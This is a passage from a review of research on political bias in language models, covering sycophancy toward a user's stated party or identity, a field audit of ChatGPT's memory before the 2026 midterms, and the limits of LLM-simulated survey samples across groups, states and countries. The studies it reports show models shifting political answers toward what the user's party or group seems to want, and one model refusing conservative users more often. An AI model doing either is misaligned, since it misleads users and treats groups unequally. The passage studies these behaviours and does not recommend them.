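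Törnberg and Schimmel still call the left lean under the standard prompt real, and they don't claim that a truly neutral prompt would remove it. They also tested a student, a retiree and "an ordinary American" as askers on the 30 most partisan items. The retiree and the ordinary American moved the answers about 0.03 further from Democrats, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican, and the student made almost no difference. The lean therefore persists with several plausible askers who aren't academics. Sycophancy explains much of how the answers change once a user declares a party, but the experiment doesn't show that it explains why they start on the left.

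### Other clues about the asker

Users seldom state their party, but their choice of words can reveal their politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms moved the answer to the other side of the issue in 16.9% of pairs for seven open models and 4.2% for three closed ones. The terms can also change what the question implies, so these shifts don't purely reflect who seems to be asking. For example, one pair replaced "Russia's unprovoked invasion" with "Russia's special military operation", which is a different account of the war.

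Demographic details mattered much less than stated politics. In the biographies, ideology explained 10% to 37% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, depending on the model. Race, gender, age and education each explained less than 2%. A researcher who varies only those four could wrongly conclude that a model treats all users alike.

We can't infer how a model responds to a user's identity from how it responds to the user's stated opinion. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models short news items with a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion, both or neither. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13, scored the replies from −10 (left) to 10 (right). When Kimi K2.5 was given only the user's group, the gap between its replies to left-wing and right-wing users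 was 15.8 points. When it was given only the user's opinion, its replies moved 5.2 points in the direction opposite to that opinion. Llama 3.3 70B had gaps of 4.6 points for group and 10.3 for opinion. Across the 13 models, those that responded more to group generally responded less to opinion (ρ = −0.76).

The prompt included the user's background and identified the user as the reader, which may have encouraged the models to tailor their replies. The scores are also imprecise. Their correlation with human ratings was 0.63 in a check of 100 replies to users who gave both their group and their opinion. Still, a test that uses only opinions would make Kimi K2.5 look resistant to sycophancy, even though it is highly sensitive to group labels.

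### A field audit of ChatGPT's memory

In all these experiments, the researchers invented the user. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, instead studied 160 people using their own ChatGPT accounts between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the US midterm elections. They lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

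Memory lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 users and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without the user asking. More than half contained psychological information about the user. Participants in Princeton's audit told the researchers their party, but the researchers didn't pass it on to ChatGPT, so any political cue had to come from what the account already contained.

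Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to 3 (favours Republicans) and were not told which answers had used memory. The repeated questions provide a baseline for how much answers differ when nothing has changed. Suppose the two answers without memory score 0 and −0.5, and the two with memory score −1 and −1.5. The four gaps between an answer with memory and one without average 1.0. Subtracting the 0.5 gap between the two answers without memory leaves a memory effect of 0.5.

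This effect averaged 0.12 standard deviations across the audit, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The Algorithms+Elections Project also found that memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. The evidence for the size of the gap (p < 0.001) is stronger than the evidence for its direction (p < 0.05).

The answers differed mostly in what they emphasised. Only 2 of 576 answers about whom to vote for recommended a candidate, and both were answers with memory. Answers with memory were also 3% shorter, according to a passage from the project that Tameez (2026) quotes in Nieman Lab. Individual answers could change much more than the average. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy received an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it, but the researchers picked this case as an illustration.

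The results are preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change. Princeton's CITP Blog reposted *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) on 18 November with the same figures and the same warning. The definition of the baseline is unclear. The summary describes it as the gap between two answers without memory, but the diagram refers to answers "in the same setting", which could include pairs with memory. Memory could make answers more variable without making them more partisan, and that extra variability would look like a memory effect if the baseline used only answers without memory.

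### What the effect sizes have in common

The figure of 0.12 counts changes in either direction, while the figure of 0.10 is what remains after opposite changes cancel out. Their ratio, five sixths, is therefore not the share of the change that favours the user's party.

How the two relate also depends on how much repeated answers vary. If they never varied, moving every answer 0.10 towards the user's party would widen the average gap by 0.10. If they instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the same units, the same shift would widen the gap by only about 0.006, because the existing variation would mask it. A widening of 0.12 would then require much larger changes that partly cancel out, or more variable answers with memory on.

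Princeton's figures are even harder to compare with the 28 to 62 points found by Törnberg and Schimmel. They measured how far the share of forced answers closer to Democrats fell after the user declared a party, on items selected for their partisan gaps. Princeton measured the average change in the slant of written answers, based on whatever ChatGPT had stored about each user. As with rewordings, a small shift can flip many forced answers that start near the dividing line.

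The comparison groups differ as well. The Algorithms+Elections Project notes that even with memory off, models can often see a user's full name and approximate location, so those answers weren't written for an anonymous user. The audit can't distinguish between several possible explanations for the small effect in the field: memory may rarely reveal a user's party clearly, ChatGPT's other instructions may restrain its answers, or the newer model may be less sycophantic.

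The five states cover several regions and different local politics, which makes the audit more informative than one in a single state. But the researchers chose them for their competitive races, so they don't represent safe states, where ChatGPT may have less coverage of the candidates to draw on. With an average of 32 participants per state, even a simple percentage for one state would have a standard error of up to about 9 points. More participants would reduce that error, but the audit would still cover only five Senate races. The participants also agreed to install a browser extension and share their answers, so they may differ from other ChatGPT users.

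### Which claims need a range of askers

A developer who only wants to know how a model answers anonymous questionnaires can test that without varying who appears to be asking. Claims about how the model responds to users, or about the model in general, require tests that do vary the asker.

| Claim | Askers needed |
|---|---|
| The model leans left on an anonymous questionnaire | None, with a few nonpartisan introductions as a check |
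| The model gives Democrats and Republicans different answers | Matching askers from both parties, with repeated answers to each |
| The model leans left in everyday use | Real users, or invented ones weighted by how common they are |
| One model is more politically stable than another | The same range of askers for both models |

Invented askers should include moderates as well as people at both political extremes. In the study by Fu and colleagues, the answers of six of the 13 models shifted less for the most right-wing group than for the group next to it, so testing only the extremes can be misleading. Each identity also needs several phrasings, for the same reason that questions do. Studies should test the asker's opinions and identity in separate conditions. Seven askers, three phrasings each, 100 items and two runs would require 4,200 answers per model, fewer than Törnberg and Schimmel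 collected from each model they tested.

Researchers should report refusals separately for each kind of asker. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues got usable answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to only 59% of their biography prompts. The model failed to answer more often when the user was conservative than when the user was liberal. They left it out of that analysis. Keeping only its valid answers would have hidden this difference in how it treated the two groups.

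Claims about a product such as ChatGPT require tests in the product itself. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to give it a user's political views. This method offers more control than real accounts and is more realistic than a one-line introduction. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) had real users rate how closely a model's explanations matched their own political views. Their ratings capture what users notice, but users may miss a slant they agree with, so independent ratings are still necessary.

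The overall figure also depends on how common each kind of asker is. Suppose a model is closer to Democrats on 74% of items when it is told nothing about the asker, 89% when the asker is progressive and 28% when the asker is conservative. If 10% of users reveal progressive views, 10% reveal conservative views and the rest reveal nothing, the weighted average is 71%. If the first two groups each make up 40% of users, the average falls to 62%. Without good data on how often users reveal their politics, researchers should publish the three separate figures so that others can apply their own weights.

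## Simulating groups and states within one country

In a simulated sample, the model answers as different people while the apparent asker stays the same. Researchers use such samples to estimate what Republicans, Black women or the residents of Ohio think, often because a real survey includes too few of them. The estimated national average is frequently close to the truth even though the estimates for groups within the country are not, so an accurate national result is weak evidence that the estimate for any one state is accurate.

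### Four tests for a simulated sample

Researchers first decide which people the sample should contain. Argyle and colleagues copied the traits of real survey respondents one by one. *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024) instead drew traits at random from a group's demographic make-up, which requires no individual records. Either way, researchers then add up the personas' answers, weighting them if some groups are over-represented.

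Most researchers put only one or a few questions in each prompt, then start a new prompt without the earlier questions and answers. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) found this approach in 66 of the 75 preprints they reviewed in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*. If every question has its own prompt, only the persona's traits connect its answers, so the way the model interprets those traits also determines which opinions go together.

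A simulated sample can pass some tests and fail others. Suppose a state is 60% Democratic and 40% Republican, and 80% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans support a policy. A model that predicts 90% and 10% gets statewide support right, at 58%, but overstates the gap between the parties by 25 percentage points.

| Test | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 58% | 58% |
| Group averages (Democrats, Republicans) | 90%, 10% | 80%, 25% |
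| Spread within groups (average variance) | 0.090 | 0.171 |
| Relation between answers (correlation with a second issue) | 0.63 | 0.30 |

For a yes-or-no item with support p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest when a group is evenly split. The last row assumes that the parties divide in the same way on a second issue and that only party links the two answers. The correlation is then the share of the total variance that party explains, which is 0.154/0.244 for the model and 0.073/0.244 for people. A researcher who checked only the overall average would accept this simulation, although party explains about twice as much of the variance among simulated voters as among real ones.

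When a survey question has a scale with more than two points, a model can get a group's average right and still make its members' answers too alike. This can't happen on a yes-or-no question, because the average determines how much the answers vary.

### An early comparison with a human survey

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early comparison of simulated and real respondents. They gave GPT-3.5 the traits of 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies (ANES) and generated 30 simulated respondents for each. Each simulated respondent rated groups such as Muslims, conservatives and the Democratic Party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

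The overall simulated averages were all within one standard deviation of the human averages, and the groups came out in much the same order from coldest to warmest. One standard deviation is a lenient standard, though, because people's ratings vary widely. When Bisbee and colleagues separated the respondents by party and race, the gaps between simulated and human averages often reached 10 to 20 points, and the simulated partisans were more hostile to the other side than real ones.

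They also estimated how each trait related to each rating, holding the other traits constant. The simulated and human estimates differed significantly in 48% of cases, and in 32% of those they had opposite signs. About 15% of the simulated estimates would therefore have misled a researcher about the direction of the relationship.

The lack of spread in simulated answers can also mislead researchers about how many people to survey. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many partisans a survey would need to detect that hostility between the parties had grown since 2012. With the simulated data, the result was 33 people for a 99% chance of detection. The same calculation with the human figures gives about 300, so a researcher who relied on the simulation would run a survey far too small.

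They considered this an easy test because the survey is well known and predates the end of the model's training. Their results on other surveys were worse. GPT-3.5 is now very old, but newer models still have the problem. When Lam and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to simulate a survey in Singapore, they also found passable averages, too little variation and distorted relationships between variables.

### Groups that agree too much

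Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, measured how often simulated groups are nearly unanimous. They divided the 2020 ANES respondents into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion. They then had GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 answer questions about abortion and unauthorised immigrants as a member of each group, and recorded the probability of each answer.

A group counted as extremely uniform if more than 95% of its answers were the same. On abortion, 40% of the groups in the human data were extremely uniform, compared with 80% of those simulated by GPT-4 or the largest Llama. On immigration, 30% of the human groups were, compared with nearly all of those simulated by GPT-4 and the two larger Llamas.

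The real difference is probably larger, because much of the uniformity in the human data comes from small samples. The survey had 6,475 respondents, so the average group contained only 16 people, and a group with one respondent is always unanimous. Even if 80% of a group holds a view, three people drawn from it have about a 50% chance of all agreeing. For the same reason, the 40% that Llama 3.1 70B scored on abortion isn't good evidence that it reproduced the variety in people's views.

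Li and colleagues suggest that models become uniform because their training rewards correct predictions. If 80% of a group holds one view, always guessing that view is right 80% of the time, while guessing in the same 80/20 split is right only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). By this measure, weighted for group size, GPT-4 scored 0.49 on abortion, while a simulation that exactly matched the distribution of human answers would have scored 0.44. Judging simulations by their accuracy on individual answers can therefore favour one that omits minority views.

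This explanation fits the first stage of training less well than later ones. Models first learn to predict text under a rule that penalises them for giving a low probability to what comes next, so their best strategy is to match the real proportions. Later training that rewards preferred answers is a more likely cause. That would also fit Santurkar and colleagues' finding that a model tuned on human feedback put over 99% of its probability on one option.

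The simulated groups' answers also did not combine into a consistent national result, whereas real survey answers do. When Li and colleagues described a person by sex, race and education, GPT-4 and the largest Llama mostly chose the most permissive abortion option. After they added religion and combined the groups again, the leading answer was that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest, or to save the woman's life. Half of the human respondents had chosen the most permissive option, so the more detailed personas gave a less accurate national result.

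### Party as a stereotype

Li and colleagues left party out of their personas. When researchers include party, models tend to rely on it too heavily. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, an unfinished draft by Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), compares many models with the 17,673 respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study (CES), a large American survey. It uses the survey's 30 questions on issues such as abortion, guns and immigration. The table shows the median error across the 30 issues for three of the models, in percentage points of support.

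| Model | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 | 20 | 14 | 33 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 29 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10 | 11 | 21 | 19 |

Gemini 3 Flash had one of the lowest overall errors but some of the largest errors within the parties. The party errors must mostly have been in opposite directions and cancelled out in the overall figure. Anyone choosing a model by its national accuracy would have chosen one that was badly wrong about both parties.

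Shor and colleagues also estimated how much weight people's traits carried in the real and simulated answers, and found that the simulated answers depended heavily on party across all the issues. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* tested newer models on three surveys and found that party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation among personas as among people. The highest figure came from GPT-6.1 Sol, the most capable model tested, whose spread within parties was only 41% of the human level. The excess correlation between unrelated issues follows from this, since personas that closely follow their party on every issue will have correlated opinions.

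The order of the traits in the prompt can also matter. Shor and colleagues shuffled the same information about 200 respondents 100 times and had GPT-3.5 answer each time. Depending on the issue, the highest and lowest levels of support differed by 6 to 20 points. This range exaggerates the typical effect because it compares the extremes of 100 runs. The standard deviation was only 1.3 to 4.0 points. Some of that could be random variation, since the share of heads in 200 independent coin flips has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. On a few issues, including two about abortion, the results varied more than independent random answers could, so the order must have mattered there.

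### Asking for the percentages

A researcher can ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each option, instead of simulating people one at a time. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared the two methods on 84 policy questions from the 2022 CES. They formed 20 groups from five ideologies, two genders and two racial categories, and used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. For each of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, they either asked for the percentages once or had the model answer 20 times as a member of the group.

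The direct percentages were closer to the human answers than the individual answers were in 77.3% of cases, and their normalised Wasserstein distance was 0.107 lower on average. The spread improved most. The 20 individual answers were often identical, and their standard deviation was on average 0.423 below the human one, while the direct method's was only 0.042 above it. Individual answers sometimes did better when a real group was almost unanimous, because the direct method then predicted too much disagreement.

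This comparison may make the direct method look better than it is, since the 20 simulated members of a group had no individual traits to tell them apart. But Ahnert and colleagues, who gave each simulated person a detailed description, also found that percentages were the most reliable choice for subgroups.

Gong and colleagues could partly predict where the direct method would go wrong. On questions it had not been fitted to, a statistical model given only the question and the group explained 53% of the variation in how far the method's answers were from the human ones. For individual answers, similar predictions were worse than guessing the average error. A pollster could therefore use the language model where it is likely to be accurate and interview people elsewhere. Conservative groups would need more interviews, because the predictions for them were worse.

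The direct method produces a table of percentages rather than individual respondents, so it can't show whether the people who support a wealth tax also support stricter gun laws.

### Matching the answers without matching the people

In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (October 2026), Kumagae and Kaneko compared simulated and real people by their full sets of answers. They used 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey (WVS) and 100 from the 2024 ANES. For each real person, they found the simulated person with the most similar answers and measured the distance between the two. They then divided the 95th percentile of these distances, which only one person in 20 exceeds, by the 95th percentile of the distances between each real person and the nearest other real person. A score of 1 means that the simulated people are as close to the real ones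 as another human sample would be.

| Source of the comparison sample | WVS | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of answers and their pairwise links | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the human answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

The third row describes an unrealistic population. Within each demographic group, every answer comes from a random member, so a person's views on abortion have no connection to their views on religion. All six language models still did worse. Some produced people who were too typical, which left unusual respondents without a match. Others, on the ANES, produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent.

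The statistical methods had a large advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people whose answers the methods were meant to match. When they adjusted the language models' answers to the human percentages for each question and group, the scores fell to 1.13–1.15 and 1.18–1.23. These scores were better than those from drawing each answer separately, but not better than those from the statistical model with pairwise links. Showing the model all of a persona's earlier answers also helped in every case. On the ANES, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are stronger than the six main models, did slightly better than separate draws.

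Simulating more people was an inefficient remedy. Three of the models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the WVS with 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones.

### Methods that restore variety

Raising the temperature makes a sample look more varied, but each persona then gives less consistent answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* compared personas with people who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. Real people moved to the other side of an issue in 8.1% of cases. With Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, personas switched sides in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases under the usual methods for adding variety, which include higher temperatures, life stories and instructions to hold mixed views. A panel simulated this way would show respondents changing their minds when nothing had happened.

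The study's own method randomly assigns each persona lasting traits: a level of political engagement, priorities among six values, and departures from the party line on particular issues. For example, a Democrat might be somewhat more conservative than most Democrats on climate policy. Less engaged personas depart from their party more often, as less engaged people do. The method then makes each persona's answers more consistent and adjusts the totals to match human percentages within each party.

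These personas switched sides in 7.4% of cases. With consistency held at 90% of the human level, their error in the correlations between issues was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two human samples. This closed about half of the gap between the best alternative and the human samples. The method had the lowest error in all six combinations of open model and survey. It worked less well on GPT-6.1 Sol. With the party totals matched, telling that model that people often hold mixed views gave an error of 1.91, compared with 2.22 for the new method.

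Li and colleagues propose the simpler method of asking about many narrow groups and combining the answers, instead of asking about one broad group. This adds variety, which is an improvement only if the averages remain correct, and on abortion the narrow groups also produced the wrong leading answer.

The more successful methods need human data. Kumagae and Kaneko's adjustment requires the real percentages for every question in every group, which a pollster would have only after running the survey. The personas with lasting differences need only national percentages by party, but their departures from the party line are random, so they can't show how Democrats in Ohio differ from Democrats in California.

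### Why success in one state does not carry over

To estimate opinion in a state, researchers weight each group's answer by its share of the population there:

θ(s) = Σ w(g, s) × μ(g, s),

summed over the groups g. Here w(g, s) is the group's share of state s, and μ(g, s) is its support for the policy in that state. If the model predicts m(g, s) instead, the error for the state is

error(s) = Σ w(g, s) × [m(g, s) − μ(g, s)].

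In the earlier example, the model overestimates support by 10 points among Democrats and underestimates it by 15 points among Republicans. The table applies those errors to states with different mixes of voters.

| Democrats / Republicans | Model | Truth | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 74% | 69% | +5 |
| 60 / 40 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| 50 / 50 | 50% | 52.5% | −2.5 |
| 30 / 70 | 34% | 41.5% | −7.5 |

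The errors cancel only when the state is 60% Democratic. A researcher who tested the model there would find no error in the overall estimate, then underestimate support by 7.5 points in the state that is 30% Democratic. More personas wouldn't help, because the errors are in the group averages.

This example assumes that support within each party is the same in every state. If 40% of Republicans in the last state support the policy instead of 25%, true support there is 52% and the error grows to 18 points. Naming the state in the prompt may help the model adjust, but researchers can find out only by comparing its answers with those of people in that state.

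Pollsters have long handled the same difficulty in human surveys with multilevel regression with poststratification. They estimate the opinion of each type of person in each state, pulling the estimates for small groups towards those for similar groups, and then weight each estimate by that type's share of the state's population. This requires knowing how many people have each combination of traits. Marbach (2026) notes in *Bounding MrP* that public census tables often give only the separate totals. If 40% of a state's people are over 50 and half are graduates, graduates over 50 could make up anything from 0% to 40% of the population. Marbach's method calculates the lowest and highest estimates of opinion that fit the known totals. A simulated sample needs the same population data, so it has the same uncertainty in addition to the model's errors.

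### What the state-level checks found

At least six studies have compared simulated results with real ones state by state. All six concern presidential votes, and similar comparisons for opinions on issues are hard to find.

*FlockVote* (2025) simulated 1,000 voters in each of the seven swing states of 2024 and predicted the winner correctly in six. Donald Trump won all seven, so a forecaster with no knowledge of individual states could have done better by picking him everywhere. *GA-S$^3$* (2025) reports 86.7% accuracy in 15 battleground states, which means 13 correct and two errors, although its text mentions three errors. A competing simulation had the same accuracy, and a third had 66.7%.

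*Matching-LLM* (2024) is the clearest case of errors cancelling. Its language model alone picked the wrong winner in eight states, wrongly giving Kamala Harris three states worth 28 electoral votes and Trump five worth 35, so its national total was close to the real one. Combining the model with past results identified no more state winners than averaging each state's 2016 and 2020 votes. A simulation should beat that kind of baseline before anyone credits it with knowledge of the states.

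The other three papers found systematic errors. *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (2024) ran one of its procedures in all 50 states, and its simulations favoured Democrats across 11 closely contested states. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), the simulated electorate moved left as a model invented more details for each persona, until every state voted Democratic. *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (2024) found that personas nearly always voted like the stereotype of their group. In a table of that paper's state-by-state results, the error for Trump was about ten times as large in Washington as in Montana.

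### Small groups, combined traits and new issues

Simulation is most attractive for small groups, where it is also hardest to check. *Multivariate MRP* (2025) pooled CES data and had 2,480 respondents in the median state but only 273 in the smallest. With 273 people, the standard error of a percentage can be as high as 3 points. If 30% of them are Democrats, the standard error for Democrats can reach 5.5 points. If a simulated result differed from the survey by that much, no one could tell whether the model or the survey was wrong.

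Combining traits makes this worse. If researchers also divided the 395 groups that Li and colleagues used among 50 states, they would have 19,750 groups, more than the number of respondents in the 2021 CES, and no ordinary survey could check them all.

Shor and colleagues' figures for GPT-3.5 only partly support their claim that models do much worse on rare groups, such as Black Republicans. The median error was 27 points for the 121 Black Republicans in the survey and 29 for White Republicans. But the model correctly predicted which side most Black Republicans took on only half the issues, compared with 83% for White Republicans. Among Democrats, the median error was 16 points for Black respondents and 9 for White ones. The 121 Black Republicans average two or three per state, so the survey can't show whether a simulation of them would work in a single state such as Georgia.

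Another problem is that some issues are absent from a model's training data. Shor and colleagues chose a 2021 survey because they were fairly sure the models had seen data from that period, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have seen summaries of the survey it was predicting. Both studies therefore tested models on familiar subjects. For a new proposal, such as a local ballot measure, a model may have little information beyond how each party usually votes. Simulations are least dependable on issues that divide people in unfamiliar ways, and pollsters often have no human data on those issues. A fair test would use questions that pollsters asked only after the model's training ended.

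### Limited uses and the checks they need

*Random Silicon Sampling* recommends simulated samples for preliminary testing, and reports generating 5,441 responses in an hour for less than a dollar. At that price, a researcher can test a draft questionnaire many times for ambiguous wording or missing answer options. Checking a problem that turns out not to be real takes a few minutes, and a small test with people may still catch problems the simulation missed.

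Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, offer two easy checks to run before collecting much human data. The first is whether the model's answer for an average person falls between its answers for the groups that make up the population. If men rate a claim's harmfulness at 2 and women at 4, the average can't be 5. The second is whether the simulated groups differ where experts expect them to and agree where experts expect no difference.

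They tried both checks on models that rated how harmful various claims might be. The average fell between men's and women's answers on at least 80% of claims in only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt. This check is harsh when men's and women's answers hardly differ, because a small random fluctuation can push the average outside the range. On the second check, GPT-3.5 produced the expected gap on abortion but also a spurious one on harmless claims such as "A circle is round." GPT-4 produced practically no gap on either. No model passed both checks. The checks take little effort and failing them is a reason to stop, though passing them wouldn't prove that a simulation is accurate.

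Other uses need human data from the start, and the kind depends on what the researcher wants to learn.

| Use | Human data needed |
|---|---|
| Finding unclear questions | A small pretest of the final wording |
| Choosing a sample size | The spread of answers in an earlier survey |
| Comparing political messages | An experiment with some of the same messages |
| Estimating a national average | Recent answers to similar questions |
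| Estimating opinion in a state | Answers by group within that state, and population counts |
| Studying which opinions go together | Complete sets of answers from individuals |

Messages need particular care because simulated people overreact to them. In one experiment in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, news stories shifted real people's views on related government spending by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Ordinary Qwen personas shifted by 0.64, and those with lasting differences by 0.39 to 0.48. The personas roughly reproduced which stories affected which opinions, so they may help a researcher choose which messages to test on people, but not predict how large the effects will be. Hullman and colleagues cite the high rate of false effects in simulated experiments, so some of the chosen messages may have no effect on people.

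Simulated answers may work best as a supplement to real ones when estimating opinion from a small survey. In *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026), a preregistered comparison on small samples, pooling real answers across similar groups did better than using simulated answers as the estimate, but not better than using them as an extra predictor alongside the human data.

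## Moving to other countries and languages

Moving a simulation from one American state to another usually keeps the language, parties and questionnaire the same, while moving it to another country often changes all three at once. If the results then get worse, the cause could be the language, the model's knowledge of the country or the survey used for comparison.

### Three changes that studies often make together

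Suppose a researcher asks a model in English to answer as an American and compares its answers with a US survey, then asks it in Arabic to answer as an Egyptian and compares those answers with an Egyptian survey. If the second match is worse, the researcher has to change one thing at a time to find out why.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| English or Arabic prompt | Egyptian persona and Egyptian survey | The effect of the prompt's language |
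| Persona with or without a nationality | Arabic prompt and Egyptian survey | The effect of naming the country |
| Egyptian or Moroccan survey | The model's answers | Which public the answers resemble more |

In 2023, Durmus and colleagues used questions from Pew and the World Values Survey to test separately the effects of naming a country and translating the questions. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté summarise the results in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025). When the questions were in English and no country was named, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Naming a country could bring the answers closer to that country's, but risked stereotyping. Translating the questions into Russian, Turkish or Chinese didn't consistently bring the answers closer to those of people who speak these languages.

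Other early studies varied fewer factors. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) used only English prompts, so it couldn't measure the effect of language. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that the same model expressed different values in English and Chinese, but this difference alone doesn't show that the Chinese answers are closer to those of Chinese people. One condition of *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) mixes languages within a prompt, putting English instructions before Arabic items and Arabic instructions before English items.

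### Prompt language against represented country

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté gave ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 39 items from the World Values Survey and 24 from the Hofstede Values Survey Module, a questionnaire common in management research. They paired each of 11 countries with one language and collected 332,640 responses. For each question or Hofstede dimension, they correlated the models' average answers with those of human respondents across the countries. A correlation of 1 means the countries have the same relative positions in the models' answers as in the human survey.

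| Prompt | Hofstede | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country named | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, country named | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, country named | 0.53 | 0.44 |

An English prompt that named no country would be identical for all 11 countries, so no correlation can be calculated for it. The other three prompts ranked in the same order by correlation for every model on both surveys. Changing the language altered the answers about as much as naming a country in English did, but those changes had little to do with how people in the countries differ. When the prompt named the country, using the local language made the models' answers match those of people there less closely.

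Correlations show only the countries' relative positions. If three countries' averages are 2, 5 and 8 on a ten-point scale and a model gives 7, 8 and 9, the correlation is perfect although the model is 5 points too high for the first country. The models understated some differences between countries. On whether abortion is justifiable, the standard deviation across countries was 45% of the mean for people's answers, but only 7% to 18% for the models' answers, depending on the prompt.

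The models' answers also tended towards the values of a few rich countries. When the models answered in Arabic as Egyptians, their answers across questions correlated at 0.41 with Egyptians' answers and 0.53 with Americans'. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the survey in Egypt left out the questions about homosexuality, prostitution, casual sex and sex before marriage.

Newer models give similar results. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 World Values Survey questions in 13 combinations of language and country. They measured how much closer different prompts brought each model's answers to the human distribution, compared with its answers in English with no country named. The distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative figure means the answers moved further away.

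| Model | Local language only | Answer as a person from the country | Predict that person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Translation alone moved the answers by 0.105 to 0.137 on average, but hardly any of that movement was towards the answers of people who speak the language. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the models, but it only reduced GPT-5.4's distance from 0.343 to 0.270. That distance could not have reached zero, because there was only one answer per prompt.

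The human comparison group also differs between the columns. Wedgwood and colleagues compared answers to the Arabic prompt that named no country with those of everyone interviewed in Arabic, but compared answers to the prompts about Egypt only with those of Egyptians. The average starting distances were nearly the same for both groups, so this difference probably explains little of the result. The improvements were largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult. A good result on cultural values may therefore overstate how well a model reproduces a country's politics.

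One explanation is that models know about other countries but don't use this knowledge unless the prompt calls for it. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025) found that models often give English-centred answers in other languages, and that stating the cultural context makes the answers more local. Nationality seems to partly substitute for more specific information. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), adding nationality to personas helped a lot when they listed only demographic traits, but only modestly when they described a person's values.

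### Whether a translated question measures the same thing

Even a careful translation can change a question. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté noticed that the World Values Survey asks in English whether casual sex is justifiable, while the German version asks about frequently changing partners and the Arabic one about sex outside a formal or marital relationship. Someone could consistently accept one and reject another.

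Measurement invariance means that a score has the same meaning in each group. Psychologists usually test for it with a model in which a person's answer x to an item depends on an underlying attitude η:

x = τ + λη + ε.

The intercept τ is the expected answer when the attitude is zero, the loading λ is how strongly the answer responds to the attitude, and ε is everything else. Invariance has three main levels. Configural invariance means that the same items reflect the same attitude in each group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and researchers need it to compare how the attitude relates to other things. Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well, and researchers need it to compare averages.

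For example, let η be support for redistribution, with a loading of 1 in both languages. Suppose one translation says the state "should help" people without work and another says it "must provide for" them. The intercepts might then be 3.4 and 2.8, so the average answers of two publics with identical attitudes would differ by 0.6 points. A model asked in both languages might show the same difference, and a researcher could mistake it for a political shift.

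One argument for local-language prompts is that people and models then answer the same version of a question, so the translation's effect cancels out if it is equal for both. Using an English prompt that names Egypt means comparing the model's answers to the English wording with people's answers to the Arabic wording. Yet English prompts had the higher correlations, so the models' difficulties with other languages may have outweighed the mismatch in wording.

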